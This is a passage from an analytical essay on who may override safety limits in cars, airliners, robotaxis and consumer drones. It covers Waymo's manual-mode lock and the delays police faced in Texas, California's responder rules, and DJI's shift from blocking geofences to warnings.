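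The regulation was probably adopted because it covers so little. In its original test, as the Japanese transport ministry (MLIT) describes it, the car stands still 1 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle and the tester pushes the accelerator to the floor. According to MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準の概要*, the car passes if it either avoids the obstacle or hits it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% more slowly than it would have been moving with no obstacle there. A car that accelerates at 3 metres per second squared would reach 10.8 km/h over 1.5 metres, so it may hit the obstacle at no more than about 7.6 km/h, with roughly half the energy it would otherwise have had.

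An amended version also covers cars creeping forward, as an automatic does when the driver releases the brake. MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要* lists vehicles, walls and pedestrians as obstacles. A creeping car must either avoid the collision or suppress the acceleration by the moment of impact. Japan will require new types of car to meet the original version from September 2028, or a year later for imports, and the amended version from September 2030.

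The test shows that flooring the accelerator does not immediately override the limit, but the driver may still be able to switch the system off. The regulation sets conditions for switching it back on and requires the car to show the driver that it is off.

A comparable system already on the road gives the driver another way to override it. Toyota's *PKSB (Parking Support Brake)* describes a function that first restricts engine power, then brakes if the driver keeps pressing the accelerator. For stationary obstacles, it works at up to about 15 km/h. It releases the brakes about two seconds after stopping the car, and the driver can then press the accelerator again and move off. The driver can also turn the function off in the settings, and it stays off after a restart.

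The two-second delay is a good compromise because it gives someone who has pressed the wrong pedal time to notice, but barely delays someone who needs to move. It doesn't stop a determined attacker, who can just wait, but it was never meant to. The same delay would not work in the IAV prototype, which is meant to stop drivers who are acting deliberately.

The delay matters most at a railway crossing, where the system may mistake a lowered barrier for a wall and the driver must get off the tracks quickly. Toyota mentions unnecessary braking at crossings. A UN group drafting a related global standard discussed the same problem in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (GTR)* (2026). A brake that held until the engine was restarted would be far more dangerous there than one that releases by itself.

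Narrow conditions also cause the system to miss real errors. Canada presented the group with 14 crashes caused by pedal mistakes, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that only a few would have triggered a system built to Regulation 175. The group plans to research whether to broaden the conditions, which would probably also cause more false alarms. Financial News (2026) reports that South Korea's standard for devices fitted to existing cars defines an error as pressing the pedal to at least 90% of full travel within a quarter of a second. As of May 2026, no vehicle had been certified under Regulation 175, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so the regulation's effect on crashes is still unknown.

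### Airbus and Boeing

Airliners have had limits on their pilots for decades, but the two main manufacturers disagree about whether a pilot should be able to exceed them. On the Airbus A320 and its successors, computers interpret the pilot's sidestick movements and, in normal operation, prevent the aircraft from stalling, banking beyond 67 degrees, or pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity, however far the pilot moves the stick. On the Boeing 777 and 787, the controls resist the pilot instead. Beyond 35 degrees of bank, for example, the computers act to roll the aircraft level again, but a pilot who applies enough force can keep turning.

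The case for Airbus is strongest when a pilot has no time to fly precisely. A crew about to hit a mountain can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will get as much lift as they can without stalling the wing. A pilot without that protection has to find the edge of a stall by feel, while frightened. Boeing's approach is based on the assumption that designers cannot foresee every emergency and that a pilot may sometimes need to damage the aircraft to save the people in it. The heavier controls still prevent most accidental excursions beyond the limits, because pilots would notice how hard they were pushing.

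People who favour Boeing's approach often cite a China Airlines flight from February 1985. The Boeing 747 lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet over the Pacific, rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. Pulling out of the dive subjected the aircraft to about five times the force of gravity, twice its design limit, and tore away parts of the tail. All 274 people on board survived. The 747 was an older design with no computerised limits, and nobody can know whether a gentler recovery would have worked. A firm limit on bank angle might also have prevented the dive, so the incident supports Boeing's approach less clearly than it first appears to.

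A Lufthansa flight from Bilbao to Munich in November 2014 is the more troubling incident for Airbus. Two of the A321's three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure how steeply the wing meets the air, froze during the climb. Because the frozen sensors gave matching readings, the computers rejected the working one. The stall protection then lowered the nose even though the aircraft was not stalling, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The captain stopped the descent by pulling back on the sidestick but had to keep holding it there. The crew regained normal control by switching off part of the air-data system, which put the aircraft into a mode without stall protection.

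This was a lockout, and the crew escaped only because they could turn off a limit that was supposed to be absolute. Airbus's limits depend on good data, and its aircraft drop most of them when the computers detect bad data. Here the computers didn't detect it, so the pilots had to. They had altitude, training and technical advice from the ground. A driver whose car wrongly brakes on a railway line may have ten seconds and no idea what is happening, so a car would need a way for the driver to turn off the limit without diagnosing the fault.

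Neither manufacturer designed its limits to stop a malicious pilot. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an A320 into the French Alps, killing 150 people. He never had to exceed an Airbus limit, because the aircraft was in a controlled descent, which every airliner makes before landing. The F-16's ground-collision system comes closer to preventing such a crash, but pilots can switch it off. An airliner version that pilots could not switch off would have to distinguish a mountainside from a runway even when its position data were wrong. Otherwise, it could prevent a crew from landing.

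## Who can switch a robotaxi to manual driving

A robotaxi has no driver, and strangers get in and out of it all day. In many models, they sit within reach of a working steering wheel and pedals. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had more than 3,000 cars in March 2026, including Jaguars that a person can still drive.

Waymo protects these cars by restricting who can enter the manual mode. The driver's controls work only after a remote employee authorises manual driving. In the notation of the union rule, this removes the manual mode from M(p) for passengers and passers-by but does little to restrict A(m), the set of things the mode allows. Press reports of police officers driving Waymos mention no reduced top speed or map boundary, so an officer who gets control can probably drive the car like an ordinary one.

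Manual driving therefore takes two people, one in the driver's seat and one far away. A thief in the car can't release the controls, and a dishonest remote employee needs an accomplice in the car. The weak point is that the remote employee could misjudge who is asking. Some Waymo staff also drive the cars. Waymo tells riders that its roadside team will reach a stopped car within a few minutes and drive them to their destination. The lock doesn't stop these employees, so Waymo has to rely on hiring, supervision and records to prevent misuse.

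### Two attempted thefts in Los Angeles

On the evening of 2 March 2024, a man got into the driver's seat of a Waymo after it dropped off a passenger in downtown Los Angeles. According to LAPD's *Suspect Arrested in Attempt Vehicle Theft of Fully Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service Vehicle* (2024), he tried to put the car into drive but could not work the controls. A Waymo representative told him over the car's communication system to get out. When he stayed, the representative called the police, who arrested him for attempted grand theft.

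In January 2025 police took another man into custody a few streets away. He had got in on the passenger side and moved to the driver's seat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man taken into custody after trying to drive off in a Waymo*. Officers said he appeared to be under the influence, and they released him at the scene. The newspaper reported that the car was not operational, which could mean the lock held or the car had stopped working for some other reason. The 2024 case is better evidence because the police describe a man trying the controls and failing.

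The two cases suggest that the lock stops somebody who sits down and tries to drive off, which is probably the most common kind of attempt on an empty car that opens its doors to the public. Neither man seems to have planned much, so the cases provide no evidence about a thief who prepares. Still, the lock removes one route to a vehicle attack. The Berlin attacker of 2016 got his truck by killing its driver, but a Waymo has no driver to overpower, and sitting in the driver's seat does not give an attacker control of the car.

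### Police officers waiting for control

The same lock also keeps a police officer from driving the car until the remote employee releases the controls, which can take a long time, as it did in two incidents in Texas in 2026.

Early on 1 March, a Waymo attempting a U-turn in Austin stopped sideways across the road as ambulances headed to a mass shooting in the city. One ambulance was behind it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* gives a timeline based on a bystander's video. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the recording and contacted Waymo, and about 30 seconds later he got into the front seat. With Waymo's help, he then took nearly a minute to disengage the autonomous mode and drive the car into a nearby parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

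A spokesperson for the local ambulance service said in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) that the car had briefly interfered with access for one ambulance, without a significant impact on patient care. She also said the officer had followed established protocol. The officer knew the procedure and the company answered quickly, so Austin is close to the best case, but the handover still took about a minute and a half from his arrival.

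On 28 May, a gas explosion and fire at a Dallas apartment building killed three people. The television station FOX 4 obtained body camera video of deputy constable Jonathan Banda dealing with an empty Waymo that sat sideways in a nearby street. KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026), which verified the video, describes him telling the car to go forward and reaching in to grab the steering wheel. When a remote assistant came on the line, Banda explained that there was a fire around the corner. More than 30 seconds later, the assistant said the system seemed to be having an issue. Banda offered to move the car himself, and the assistant replied that he first needed Banda's agency and badge number.

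The employee eventually released the car, and Banda drove it out of the way. Banda told FOX 4 that another fire engine was then coming down the street with hoses the crews needed. FOX 10 Phoenix carried FOX 4's report in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*. KERA reported that the entire interaction lasted about three and a half minutes.

Waymo disputes that its car delayed anyone. It says the car was yielding to traffic in the middle of a three-point turn, and that the street stayed clear and other vehicles passed unimpeded. Even if cars could pass, there may have been too little room for a fire engine. Nobody has shown that the delay made the fire worse.

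Blocked streets are common enough to worry officials. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) reports that Austin had received complaints about 172 Waymo incidents since July 2024. The city deemed 33.7% of them safety issues, or about 58 in 20 months. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote that the agency had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police, firefighters and paramedics. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that NHTSA is demanding a solution from the manufacturers.

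Mary Ellen Carroll, San Francisco's head of emergency management, testified that police and firefighters were having to move stuck cars themselves. Futurism, citing the news site SFGate, reports that responders were tired of serving as "roadside assistance".

Thefts are rare partly because Waymo's lock works, and most blockages probably end without anyone needing to drive the car, so two thefts and dozens of blockages don't show that the lock is too strict. The Texas cases do show that a genuine officer can lose one to three minutes, much of it after somebody at Waymo has answered.

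### California limits the time to answer

Texas responded to such incidents with rules requiring licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). California's rules go into more detail. Since 1 July 2026, companies deploying driverless vehicles that weigh less than 10,001 pounds fully loaded have had to certify that responders can reach them and move their cars. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* gives different powers to different people:

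| Power | Who has it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reach remote staff by telephone or through the car | Emergency response officials | 30 seconds |
| Have remote staff stop the car, move it or let the official move it | Emergency response officials | None |
| Use an override system in the car, if it has one | Law enforcement and firefighters | None |
| Order a company's cars out of an area | Emergency response officials | Two minutes for the company to pass on the order |

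The "override system" in the third row gives access to a manual mode. The statute behind the rule, as FindLaw prints it, describes a system in the vehicle "that allows someone physically present to move the vehicle".

The override clause begins with "if", so it does not require a company to fit an override. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the press release about the rules, lists "access to manual vehicle override systems" among the requirements without mentioning that condition.

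The override clause also leaves out paramedics. It names only law enforcement and firefighters, although a draft of the definitions in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also counts emergency medical personnel as first responders. An ambulance crew stuck behind a robotaxi in San Francisco can ask remote staff for help, but the clause gives it no right to use the override. A federal bill that San Francisco's mayor backed in July 2026 would fill this gap. According to The Star, it would require companies to run a hotline for responders and regulators to set minimum rules on how ambulance crews can move a robotaxi.

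Leaving paramedics out shrinks M(p) but adds very little security, because they are unlikely to steal a robotaxi. They may also need to move one, since an ambulance could well reach a blockage before the police do.

#### The Dallas timings under the 30-second rule

The California rule did not apply in Dallas, but the Dallas timings are a useful test of it. *A Dallas Deputy Constable Had to Physically Drive a Leaderless Waymo*, from the car site Guessing Headlights, reports that Banda waited more than a minute for a reply after pressing the button for help. After the employee came on the line, he waited another two minutes and eight seconds for control.

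The whole episode lasted about 210 seconds, including 128 after the answer. The first 82 seconds included the shouting and the grab at the steering wheel, so the wait for an answer was between 60 and 82 seconds. An answer within 30 seconds would have saved 30 to 52 seconds, but Banda would still have needed about two minutes 40 seconds to three minutes to get the car moving.

So Waymo could have met the California standard and still taken more than two minutes to hand over the car after answering. In Austin, too, most of the delay came after the officer had reached Waymo, although that time included the drive to the garage.

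The 30-second limit is still worth having. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, a city employee who called Waymo spent nearly an hour on hold, according to Briefly's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. The rule also requires the people who answer to have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, which should rule out a general customer service line. But the rule sets no time limit for the step that took longest in Dallas.

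The two-minute limit has a similar gap. Emergency officials can send a company a temporary geofence, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of receiving it. The press release says that cars already inside must exit, but the regulation sets no deadline for their exit. A working car will probably leave promptly, but one stuck sideways with a software problem will stay where it is. The geofence is therefore better at keeping more robotaxis away from a fire than at removing one that is already blocking a fire engine.

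#### Shortening the handover

A legal deadline for moving the car would be the obvious addition, but it has to be short to help in an emergency. The version of California's bill SB 1246 described in a California State Assembly committee analysis gave companies up to five minutes to move an obstructing car that could still drive, and 30 minutes if it needed field staff or a tow. The Dallas car would have met the five-minute deadline. The bill also required an override in every commercial driverless car and let emergency officials, tow operators and local incident technicians use it. That would help to clear streets, but somebody would have to check the credentials of each group added to M(p).

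Checking credentials takes time because a wrong decision gives someone full control of a car. Waymo or a regulator could reduce the harm a wrong decision could do by limiting manual mode. An officer at a fire usually needs to move the car only a short distance. If manual mode were initially capped at 10 km/h, the officer could cover 100 metres in 36 seconds, and the car would have one twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h. The employee could then release the car at once, take the badge number while the officer was driving, and lift the cap only after checking it. The cap would have to be enforced by the gate or the motor controller, not the planner.

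Training also shortens the handover. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person at more than 150 agencies. Austin is an example of what this training can achieve, but the programme has to reach every agency whose officers might arrive first, including a county constable's office.

Before responders work in front of a stopped car, they also need to know that it will stay stopped. An earlier draft of California's rules would have required an indicator that responders could read from outside the car. The state dropped that requirement over the objections of SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency. The final text requires only an indicator inside the cabin that shows when the autonomous technology is engaged.

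### Remote staff who suggest a path

Waymo usually relies on a different fallback, in which nobody drives manually. When the software cannot interpret something, it sends a request to a remote assistant, who views the car's exterior cameras and answers a question, picks a lane or proposes a path. The software then determines whether to follow that guidance. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that the remote staff "do not remotely drive the vehicles" (Tangermann, 2026, *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*). A Tesla executive told the same hearing that nobody can access the acceleration, braking and steering controls from outside his company's cars.

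California's draft definitions make the same distinction between a remote assistant, who gives the vehicle information, advice or a revised goal, and a remote driver, who brakes, steers or accelerates in real time.

Remote assistance is a better design than remote driving for preventing misuse. The assistant's proposal goes to the car's planner, so the assistant can only choose among actions that the autonomous mode already allows. If a malicious assistant proposes a path through a crowd, the car's own sensors detect the people and the planner rejects the path.

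The protection is weaker when the car requests help because it cannot resolve a question itself. If the software cannot tell whether a lane is closed and the assistant wrongly answers that it is open, the software accepts the answer. Only the safeguards that the car can check with its own sensors therefore remain fully effective. When a safeguard relies on a person's answer, its reliability depends on that person and on the image on their screen.

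At and around the hearing, Senator Ed Markey said that remote staff might be working from out-of-date information, and warned that hostile actors who took over an overseas centre could gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". If the companies describe their systems accurately, that warning applies much more to remote driving than to path suggestions. But intruders could still do damage by stopping cars, and California expects remote staff to have the power to immobilise a car.

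#### When suggestions are not enough

An assistant's suggestion is useless if the software that has to carry it out has failed. In Dallas, an assistant on the line understood that the car had to move but could not get it to do so. Someone had to bypass the planner, just as the Lufthansa crew had to switch off part of the system that was pushing their aircraft down.

The car can also make wrong decisions when nothing has broken. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis over problems with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where people direct the traffic, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. One car had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who works on autonomous system safety, told Axios after the Austin shooting that humans have "an amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation", which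 is where machine learning does worst. That weakness remains if the car makes the final decision.

The number of staff sets another limit. In March 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. That can be plenty on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at once. But if 1,000 cars needed help at the same moment and each request took a minute, the assistants would need about 14 minutes to handle them all, and many cars would need help again at the next junction.

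Waymo's cars can cross junctions with dead traffic lights, but they sometimes check with a person first. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo said, a "concentrated spike" of these requests created a backlog and left cars blocking traffic, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*. Police and firefighters had to move cars themselves or arrange tow trucks, according to Briefly.

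Waymo lawyer Allison Drutchas later said that the usual extra check had been counterproductive. In Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026), she describes the lesson as identifying when and where a car should rely on its own assessment and proceed without an answer, treating the junction as a four-way stop. This change is sensible because it lifts a safeguard only in conditions that make it harmful, and the car still has to yield to other traffic.

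Remote help also needs a working connection. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Waymo's cars could not have received any remote assistance if the blackout had brought down all wireless communications. The same failure would presumably prevent a remote employee from authorising manual driving, so the officer in the street would lose both ways of moving the car. California requires companies to use a redundant communications network and to describe what happens if the link fails, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

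A key held by local fire stations would work without a network. Fire crews already use keys to take over lifts. However, if hundreds of stations hold copies, one will eventually go missing, and an attacker could use it without persuading anyone. A key that allowed only slow manual driving would be a reasonable compromise for areas where communications might fail.

### Cars without a steering wheel

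A manufacturer can avoid the question of who may drive by leaving out the manual controls. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. It has no driver's seat, so nobody can steal it by getting in and driving away. In the notation of the union rule, a passenger's M(p) contains only the autonomous mode, even if the passenger successfully impersonates a police officer.

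American safety standards were written for vehicles with human drivers, so vehicles without manual controls need either new rules or exemptions. NHTSA is working on several changes. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Modernization of FMVSS No. 102* (2026), a proposal it published in March, would exempt vehicles that have an automated driving system and no manually operated driving controls from having to show a driver which gear the car is in. NHTSA reasons that the display prevents people from selecting the wrong gear, and that no person selects a gear in these vehicles.

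The proposal gives no such relief to vehicles that keep their controls. NHTSA says they must still meet all existing safety requirements, whether or not they also drive themselves, and this includes conventional vehicles that a company has converted. This is the right rule for a car like Waymo's Jaguar, because an officer who takes the wheel in an emergency needs the gear display as much as any other driver, and probably more, having never sat in that car before.

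The display proposal also gives manufacturers a small reason to remove the controls. A gear display costs little, but a series of similar exemptions would make cars without steering wheels progressively easier to certify than cars with them. NHTSA counts lower compliance costs as the main benefit and expects no loss of safety. That seems correct for a working car, but the proposal does not address how people will move one that has failed.

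If a car without manual controls fails, it has to move under its own software, with remote help, or on a tow truck. California requires manufacturers to explain how a car will come to a controlled stop after a failure, moving a safe distance from the traffic lanes if practicable. If it stops in the wrong place, remote staff may be able to move it as an official directs. The regulation lists this as one of three options, joined by "or", with the others being to immobilise the car or to let the official move it. Read literally, the clause could be satisfied by staff who can only immobilise the car, which wouldn't help if it had already stopped in front of an ambulance.

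There is little public information on how this works in practice. Axios reports that some Zoox robotaxis got stuck for about 10 minutes in an area of Las Vegas blocked by police activity. That is nearly three times as long as the delay in Dallas, but the circumstances differed, and one incident is not enough to tell whether a steering wheel would have helped.

The deadlines in SB 1246 give a better idea of the delay towing causes, since the bill allowed six times as long for a car that needed a tow or field staff as for one that could drive. Another California State Assembly committee analysis describes a requirement for either a manual override or an alternative duty on the manufacturer, which could allow cars without manual controls. The alternative has to work even when the car's main computer has failed.

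A trained worker could drive the car from the pavement with a portable controller. The federal definition of manually operated driving controls covers only controls that an occupant uses and can reach, so on a plain reading, a vehicle with a portable controller could still qualify for the exemption. But the controller would be a manual mode, with the same need for a low speed cap and a decision about who may carry one. An advantage is that the worker would be outside, with a clear view of the people around the car.

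## Drone flight limits that operators can unlock or fly without

Software on consumer drones helps beginners by holding the aircraft in place when the pilot lets go of the controls, capping its speed and, on some models, braking for obstacles. These aids mostly make up for a lack of skill, so a manual mode can reasonably drop them. Geofences around airports and radio signals that identify the drone to the authorities protect people who have nothing to do with the flight, so they should stay on in every flight mode.

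Drones from DJI, a Chinese company, appear to work this way. NBC 7 San Diego's *Drone company's software will no longer stop flights over wildfires* puts DJI's share of the global market at about 70%. But DJI has since replaced most of its geofence in Europe and the United States with warnings, which opened far more airspace than any manual mode could.

### What Sport and Manual modes switch off

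DJI (2024) describes three flight modes in its manual for the Avata 2, a 377-gram drone that the pilot flies while wearing video goggles. In Normal mode the drone hovers precisely and stops when the pilot releases the accelerator. Sport mode raises the top speed, and DJI tells pilots to allow at least 30 metres for braking. Manual mode disables every flight assistance function, including precise hovering and automatic braking.

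The speed cap can be quite low. According to DroneDJ (2022), Normal mode limited the original Avata to 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h) and a tilt of 25 degrees. The newer model also starts in a beginner mode, which limits it to 1 metre per second until the pilot turns the mode off in a menu.

An obstacle-avoidance aid can fail at high speed even when it is switched on. DJI's *Phantom 4 Series Disclaimer and Safety Guidelines* warns that this older drone cannot stop at a safe distance from an obstacle when flying faster than 14 metres per second. The invented delivery robot's rule about stopping for people failed at higher speeds for the same reason.

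DJI restricts entry to Manual mode through hardware. Pilots need a two-stick controller to use it, and DJI's *FAQ* recommends the one-handed motion controller, which has no Manual mode, to people who want to learn quickly. In the notation of the union rule, Manual mode is not in M(p) for a beginner who owns only the motion controller. That beginner can't enter Manual mode by pressing the wrong button, though anyone can buy the two-stick controller.

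Flying without the aids makes sense for a skilled pilot, who may want to go through a gap that the software would block. Removing the speed cap is harder to justify because the cap, like the delivery robot's, also protects bystanders.

### What stays on in every mode

DJI's manual makes no exception for any flight mode when it describes the drone's geofence and height limits. It is more explicit about Remote ID, a signal that works as an electronic number plate. The drone broadcasts it from takeoff to shutdown and cannot take off if the identification system fails its self-test. If the system fails in flight, the pilot gets an alarm.

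Switching to Manual makes the drone more agile but apparently doesn't give the pilot any extra airspace. The geofence seems to restrict the pilot's own commands too, although the only evidence for this is the lack of any stated exception. The height limit is weaker than it looks, because pilots set the maximum themselves and DJI asks them to choose a value that complies with local law.

The Avata 2 manual describes five kinds of zone, which differ mainly in who can lift the restriction:

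| Zone | What the drone does | How the operator can proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Refuses to take off or enter | Apply to DJI and wait for manual approval |
| Authorization | Refuses by default | Unlock it with a verified DJI account |
| Altitude | Flies only below a set height | Apply to DJI and wait for manual approval |
| Enhanced Warning | Shows a warning | Confirm the warning |
| Warning | Shows a warning | Carry on |

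DJI also limited where an unlocked drone could fly. Once a drone enters an unlocked zone, it cannot fly out again, so a pilot with permission to inspect one building can't fly on to the airport next door. However, a drone that took off outside the zone can't return to its starting point, even if its battery is running low, so the pilot has to plan a landing inside the zone.

### From a voluntary fence to a warning

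DJI introduced its geofence in 2013, when consumer drones were new and few countries had detailed rules for them. In January 2015, one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds. Kedmey (2015) reported that DJI responded with an update to block flights within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington and around more than 10,000 airports. The company called the update mandatory, but most owners could decline to download it.

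Senator Chuck Schumer introduced legislation to require geofencing in every drone sold in America, but it stalled (Leswing, 2015). In November 2015 DJI announced a version of its geofencing system that let identified users unlock some zones themselves. The update would also add temporary restrictions, such as those around wildfires, according to The Verge's *DJI will now help drone pilots avoid forest fires*.

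DJI then replaced blocking with warnings, region by region. According to DJI (2025), the change reached the United Kingdom and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France, in January 2024. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the remaining EU countries in January 2025. In the United States, it took effect on 13 January 2025. Former Restricted Zones there became Enhanced Warning Zones, drawn from official Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) maps. Pilots can now fly into these zones after confirming a message.

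The change covered most of DJI's consumer, enterprise and agricultural models, according to *DJI Removes Majority Of Its Drone Geofencing Restrictions*, by the British retailer Heliguy. Owners of some older models still had to ask DJI to unlock a restricted zone, but no longer had to upload proof of authorisation.

### Why DJI stopped blocking

DJI argues on principle that the operator is responsible for where a drone flies. In a reply to critics, it pointed out that regulators had had more than a decade to require geofencing and had chosen other measures. The FAA confirmed to NBC 7 San Diego that it does not require geofencing.

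In *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying*, Hollister put critics' questions to two DJI executives. Adam Welsh, the company's head of global policy, replied that a Cessna doesn't prevent its pilot from flying anywhere either. That comparison leaves out training. A Cessna pilot has to earn a licence, whereas Welsh said that when DJI started, anybody could buy a drone in a shop and fly it within 30 minutes. American hobby drone pilots now have to pass a safety test, but it is far less demanding than earning a pilot's licence.

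The better argument is that the geofence locked out people who had permission to fly. The FAA's automated system, LAANC, can approve flights near airports instantly, but the pilot then had to apply to DJI as well, where an employee reviewed every application. Welsh said DJI tried to answer within an hour, day and night, but a surveyor with an FAA time slot to photograph a roof could still lose the slot while waiting. He estimated that about half of America's urban areas lie in controlled airspace.

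Fire and police crews had the same problem with more at stake. Wayne Baker, who works with public safety agencies for DJI, said crews sometimes ran into restrictions daily or weekly. DJI had created a programme for approved organisations, but pilots still had trouble when they travelled to another area or changed logins. Neither executive could cite a case in which a delay had caused a death, though Baker thought it reasonable to infer that delays had reduced some victims' chances.

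These delays are a good reason to change the unlocking process, but not necessarily to abolish the geofence. Much of the wait came from DJI's manual review of flights that the FAA had already approved. If the drone had unlocked automatically for FAA-approved flights, the surveyor could have taken off at once, and the geofence would still have restricted everyone else. Fire crews can't always arrange approval in advance, so they would have needed a standing permission that worked across districts and logins. DJI would have needed the FAA to share approvals in a form its drones could check. That may have been difficult, but DJI doesn't discuss the option in either of its published explanations.

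The delays are an even weaker reason for lifting the geofence around the White House, where very few people have a legitimate reason to fly a drone. Hollister asked why DJI hadn't kept blocking flights at the most sensitive sites. Welsh said the company had considered this but decided it would still take responsibility away from the operator. Baker added that military bases use their own barriers to keep cars out rather than relying on carmakers, and that drone detection equipment had matured.

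DJI also wrote that the geofence had always been an educational tool and not a means of enforcement. This appears to conflict with its own manual, which describes Restricted Zones as places where "flight is prevented". According to Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, DJI had previously promoted the system as protection for sensitive and high-profile sites.

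### The critics' reply

The most credible critic is Brendan Schulman, who used to run DJI's policy work. Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* quotes him saying there was "substantial evidence over the years" that geofencing contributed significantly to aviation safety. He expected the change to matter most for pilots who know little about airspace rules.

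Tom Adams of DroneShield, which sells defences against drones, also predicted that incidents would "most certainly" increase, according to Commercial UAV News. He may be right, but his company stands to gain sales from such an increase.

Welsh responds that the fence never stopped people with bad intentions. That is probably true of a determined attacker, and people can also avoid one manufacturer's voluntary limit by buying a different drone. The Justice Department describes a man in Guam who filmed military installations and told the FBI in April 2025 that he used a particular drone because it had fewer restrictions. "You get away with a lot of things," he said. For someone choosing what to buy, M(p) in effect includes the modes of every drone on the market, so the least restricted product determines what that person can do.

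But Schulman is talking about the owner who doesn't know the rules or hasn't bothered to check. A block works well on that person because getting past it takes a deliberate decision, while a warning works only if the pilot reads and believes it. DroneDJ's *Feds charge drone pilot after MLB stadium no-fly violation* reports that a pilot flew over baseball's All-Star Game near Atlanta in July 2025 despite a no-fly warning. He later pleaded guilty and received six months' probation and a $500 fine.

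Some owners may also still rely on a geofence that no longer exists. In September 2025 a man in Portland, Oregon, flew a drone in a restricted area around a Homeland Security office. In *Sentencing Letter*, his lawyer, Haub (2025), told the court that the man had believed his Chinese-made drone would not operate in a restricted area. The letter doesn't name the manufacturer, and a lawyer asking for a light sentence has good reason to present the flight as an honest mistake. Still, the mistake is easy to make, because for a decade the most popular drones would not take off in many such places.

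### The collision over Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, four days before the American change took effect, a DJI drone hit an aircraft that was fighting the Palisades fire. According to the plea agreement described in the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), Peter Akemann launched the drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the fire damage. He flew it at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of it before it struck the aircraft, a Super Scooper water-dropping plane with two crew members on board.

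The impact made a hole about three by six inches in the left wing. The plane landed safely, but repairs cost at least $65,169. NBC 7 San Diego reported that officials halted all firefighting flights for 30 minutes and that the plane was out of service for four days.

In September 2025 a judge sentenced Akemann to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, according to KESQ's *Man who crashed drone into Super Scooper during Palisades Fire* (2025). Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025) reports that he also had to pay a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution, which included the rent Los Angeles County had paid for the grounded plane. The judge cited the need to deter others. Akemann's lawyer said he had only wanted to see whether a friend's house had burned down.

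#### Would a geofence have stopped the drone?

DJI's blocking system was still in use on the day of the crash, so its removal didn't cause the collision. Akemann's lawyers said he had relied on the geofence and that it had failed, according to *The drone pilot who took out an LA firefighting plane pleads guilty*. The article also gives DJI's explanation that the system would have stopped a drone from entering a temporary no-fly zone only if the pilot had let it download the current list of restrictions.

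The FAA had banned drone flights near the fires, and Welsh told Hollister that DJI had put a zone over them. Users could unlock this zone themselves, because firefighters often need to fly drones in such places. It is not publicly known whether Akemann's drone had loaded the zone.

If the drone didn't have the current list of restricted zones, the geofence could not have made any difference. If it did, the pilot would have had to stop and identify himself to continue. A man curious about a friend's house might well have turned back then, though a determined pilot would have carried on. The most useful improvement would have been to make sure the drone had the current list before a flight, since neither a block nor a warning works without it. Emergency officials in California can send temporary zones straight to robotaxi companies, but a drone gets no updates if its owner hasn't gone online.

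Drones could also be built to take off only with an up-to-date list of restricted areas, but that would ground a rescue team in a valley with no signal. Allowing a list up to a day old would be a workable compromise for ordinary users, though it could lack the restrictions around a fire that started that morning.

### What the incident counts can show

The available wildfire figures don't show whether more drones entered forbidden airspace after DJI's decision. California's fire agency told NBC 7 San Diego that it had recorded 125 drone incursions over wildfires from 2018 to 2024, or about 18 a year. There were 168 over the Palisades and Eaton fires in a few days, all before DJI's change.

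Those figures show that the old system let many drones through, but not how many it stopped, because a drone that can't take off is never counted as an incursion. They also don't separate DJI drones from others or show which drones had current maps. The Los Angeles fires burned beside a huge city, with far more drone owners and people watching the sky than there usually are near a forest fire.

Sightings near airports have similar problems. A pilot flying at 250 km/h who glimpses a small object may have seen a bird or a balloon, and two crews may report the same drone. Some of the drones will have had permission to fly there. Reports also rise when news coverage prompts people to look for drones. An increase in yearly sightings could therefore mean more violations, more drones or more attention.

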